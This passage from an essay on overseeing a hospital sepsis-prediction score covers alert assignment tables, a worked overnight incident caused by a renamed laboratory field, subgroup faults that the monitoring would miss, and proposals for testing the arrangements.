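| Test the monitor | Daily invented patient with a missing result | No test alert within an hour | IT analyst on duty | IT manager on call | Same day | Put a warning on all scores |
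| Restart | Repair tested | Two normal hourly counts | AI director | Deputy director | None | Keep the score suspended |

The director is responsible for the whole table. If nobody has explained a missing-input alert within 30 minutes, the warning appears on all scores automatically.

### A renamed field at two in the morning

At 02:00 on a Tuesday, an update to the records system renames the laboratory result field. The informatics lead approved the update the previous Friday but missed the name change in the release notes. At 02:15, a patient who should have scored 40 scores 15, and no alert appears.

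The 03:00 count shows the result missing for all 200 patients, and the system alerts the IT analyst. She is busy with the update and assumes the alert is a harmless side effect. She hasn't acknowledged it by 03:15, so the system alerts the IT manager. He phones the laboratory, learns that it is sending results normally, and puts the warning on all scores at 03:25. If he had slept through the call, the warning would have appeared at 03:30.

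The nursing supervisor then starts bedside screening on every ward. Each nurse has about 12 patients and spends five minutes on each, so the screening takes an hour. A nurse finds the patient at about 04:00, and he gets antibiotics at 05:00. Without the fault, a correct alert at 02:15 might have led to antibiotics at 03:15, an hour and three quarters earlier. Without the hourly count, he might have waited until the morning ward round, and the fault could have gone on affecting other patients for weeks.

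At 08:00 the informatics lead finds the new field name. Staff test the repair on the invented patient and install it at 11:00. The counts at 12:00 and 13:00 are normal, and the director removes the warning. An analyst then recalculates the overnight scores and tells the wards which other patients should have triggered an alert.

The first check failed and let the update through, and the analyst misunderstood the alert. The fault was still short-lived because the hourly count was independent of the release notes and the alert didn't rely on one person.

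### A fault the table would miss

Now suppose an update makes the score useless for women who have just given birth. All the data still arrive, and the total number of alerts barely changes. The hospital has one sepsis case a month in this group, and the score now misses all of these cases instead of 40%.

The fault raises the expected number of misses over four weeks from 16 to about 16.6, far below the threshold of 23. Nurses never see three such patients in 24 hours. Over a year, the fault causes about seven extra misses, each of which can look like bad luck.

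A separate running count for the maternity ward would help. If the score normally misses 40% of cases, it will miss five in a row by chance only 1% of the time, so staff would have good reason to investigate after five months. Subasri and colleagues found that some data shifts reduced the model's performance much more in particular groups. After the changes in blood testing, for example, its ability to rank patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12 on the usual 0.5-to-1 scale.

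A hospital can't keep a separate count for every possible group of patients. Patients in a group might share a drug, a language or a rare illness and be spread over many wards. The accuracy check also depends on somebody eventually diagnosing sepsis, so a case that both the score and the doctors miss is never counted.

### Scapegoats, old tables and small hospitals

Naming a director gives a hospital an obvious person to blame. Porter and colleagues warn that frontline operators can end up in this position, and so could a director without money or staff.

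The director's best protection is real authority, including the power to keep a system off until the hospital provides enough staff to oversee it. The director should also keep a written record of requests that management refused. Without this power, the role fails York's test of being achievable, and a director would be wise to turn it down. Having no director wouldn't remove the risk of scapegoating, since the hospital could still blame the night nurse.

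Tables of names also go out of date quickly. Suppose a table names ten people, and each has a 20% chance of leaving their post within a year. The chance that all ten are still there after six months is 0.8^(10 × 0.5), or 33%. The hospital should therefore connect the table to its staff rota and send a test alert to each holder and deputy every month, to find gaps before a real alert goes unanswered, which could delay treatment.

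A small hospital with no IT analyst at night could share staff with other hospitals, much as CLIA lets one person direct up to five laboratories. Pooling the hospitals' accuracy figures is riskier because it can hide a fault at one of them. If five small hospitals each had eight sepsis cases in four weeks, and a fault at one doubled its misses from 40% to 80%, the combined total would reach the threshold of 23 misses only about one time in seven. Each hospital should therefore keep its own counts, especially of missing inputs, which don't depend on diagnoses. A hospital that can't arrange for anyone to answer an alert at night should consider switching the score off at night.

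The automated monitor can fail too. A second monitor would also need watching, so it is better to make the first one's failure obvious. OpenAI's system does this by stopping the models' output, and the hospital could put a warning on all scores whenever the hourly count fails to arrive. The daily test with an invented patient would catch a monitor that still runs but no longer detects missing results. But if the monitor breaks down every week, nurses may learn to ignore the warning, as the officers of the Royal Majesty may have learned to ignore the letters on their GPS receiver.

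### What has been tested

The York diagrams and the governance framework are proposals, and the papers don't measure whether organisations that use them miss fewer hazards. The evidence on drift detection comes from past patient records and concerns a model's accuracy rather than missed hazards. OpenAI has described how fast it can halt a model, but that doesn't show how often it will halt one in time. The case for a director, scheduled thresholds and batch ownership in hospital AI rests mostly on arithmetic and analogy with other fields. The evidence on second inspection is more direct, because experimenters counted how many known defects or targets people missed.

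Hospitals could test the assignment table in a similar way, by planting faults in a copy of the score that doesn't affect patient care. Staff would know about the trial but not when a fault would occur. If hospitals with the table caught 80% of the faults in time and hospitals without it caught 40%, about 25 faults in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference, assuming the results were independent. The trial should include faults that affect only one group of patients, because a table that helps staff catch a renamed field could still fail on faults like these.
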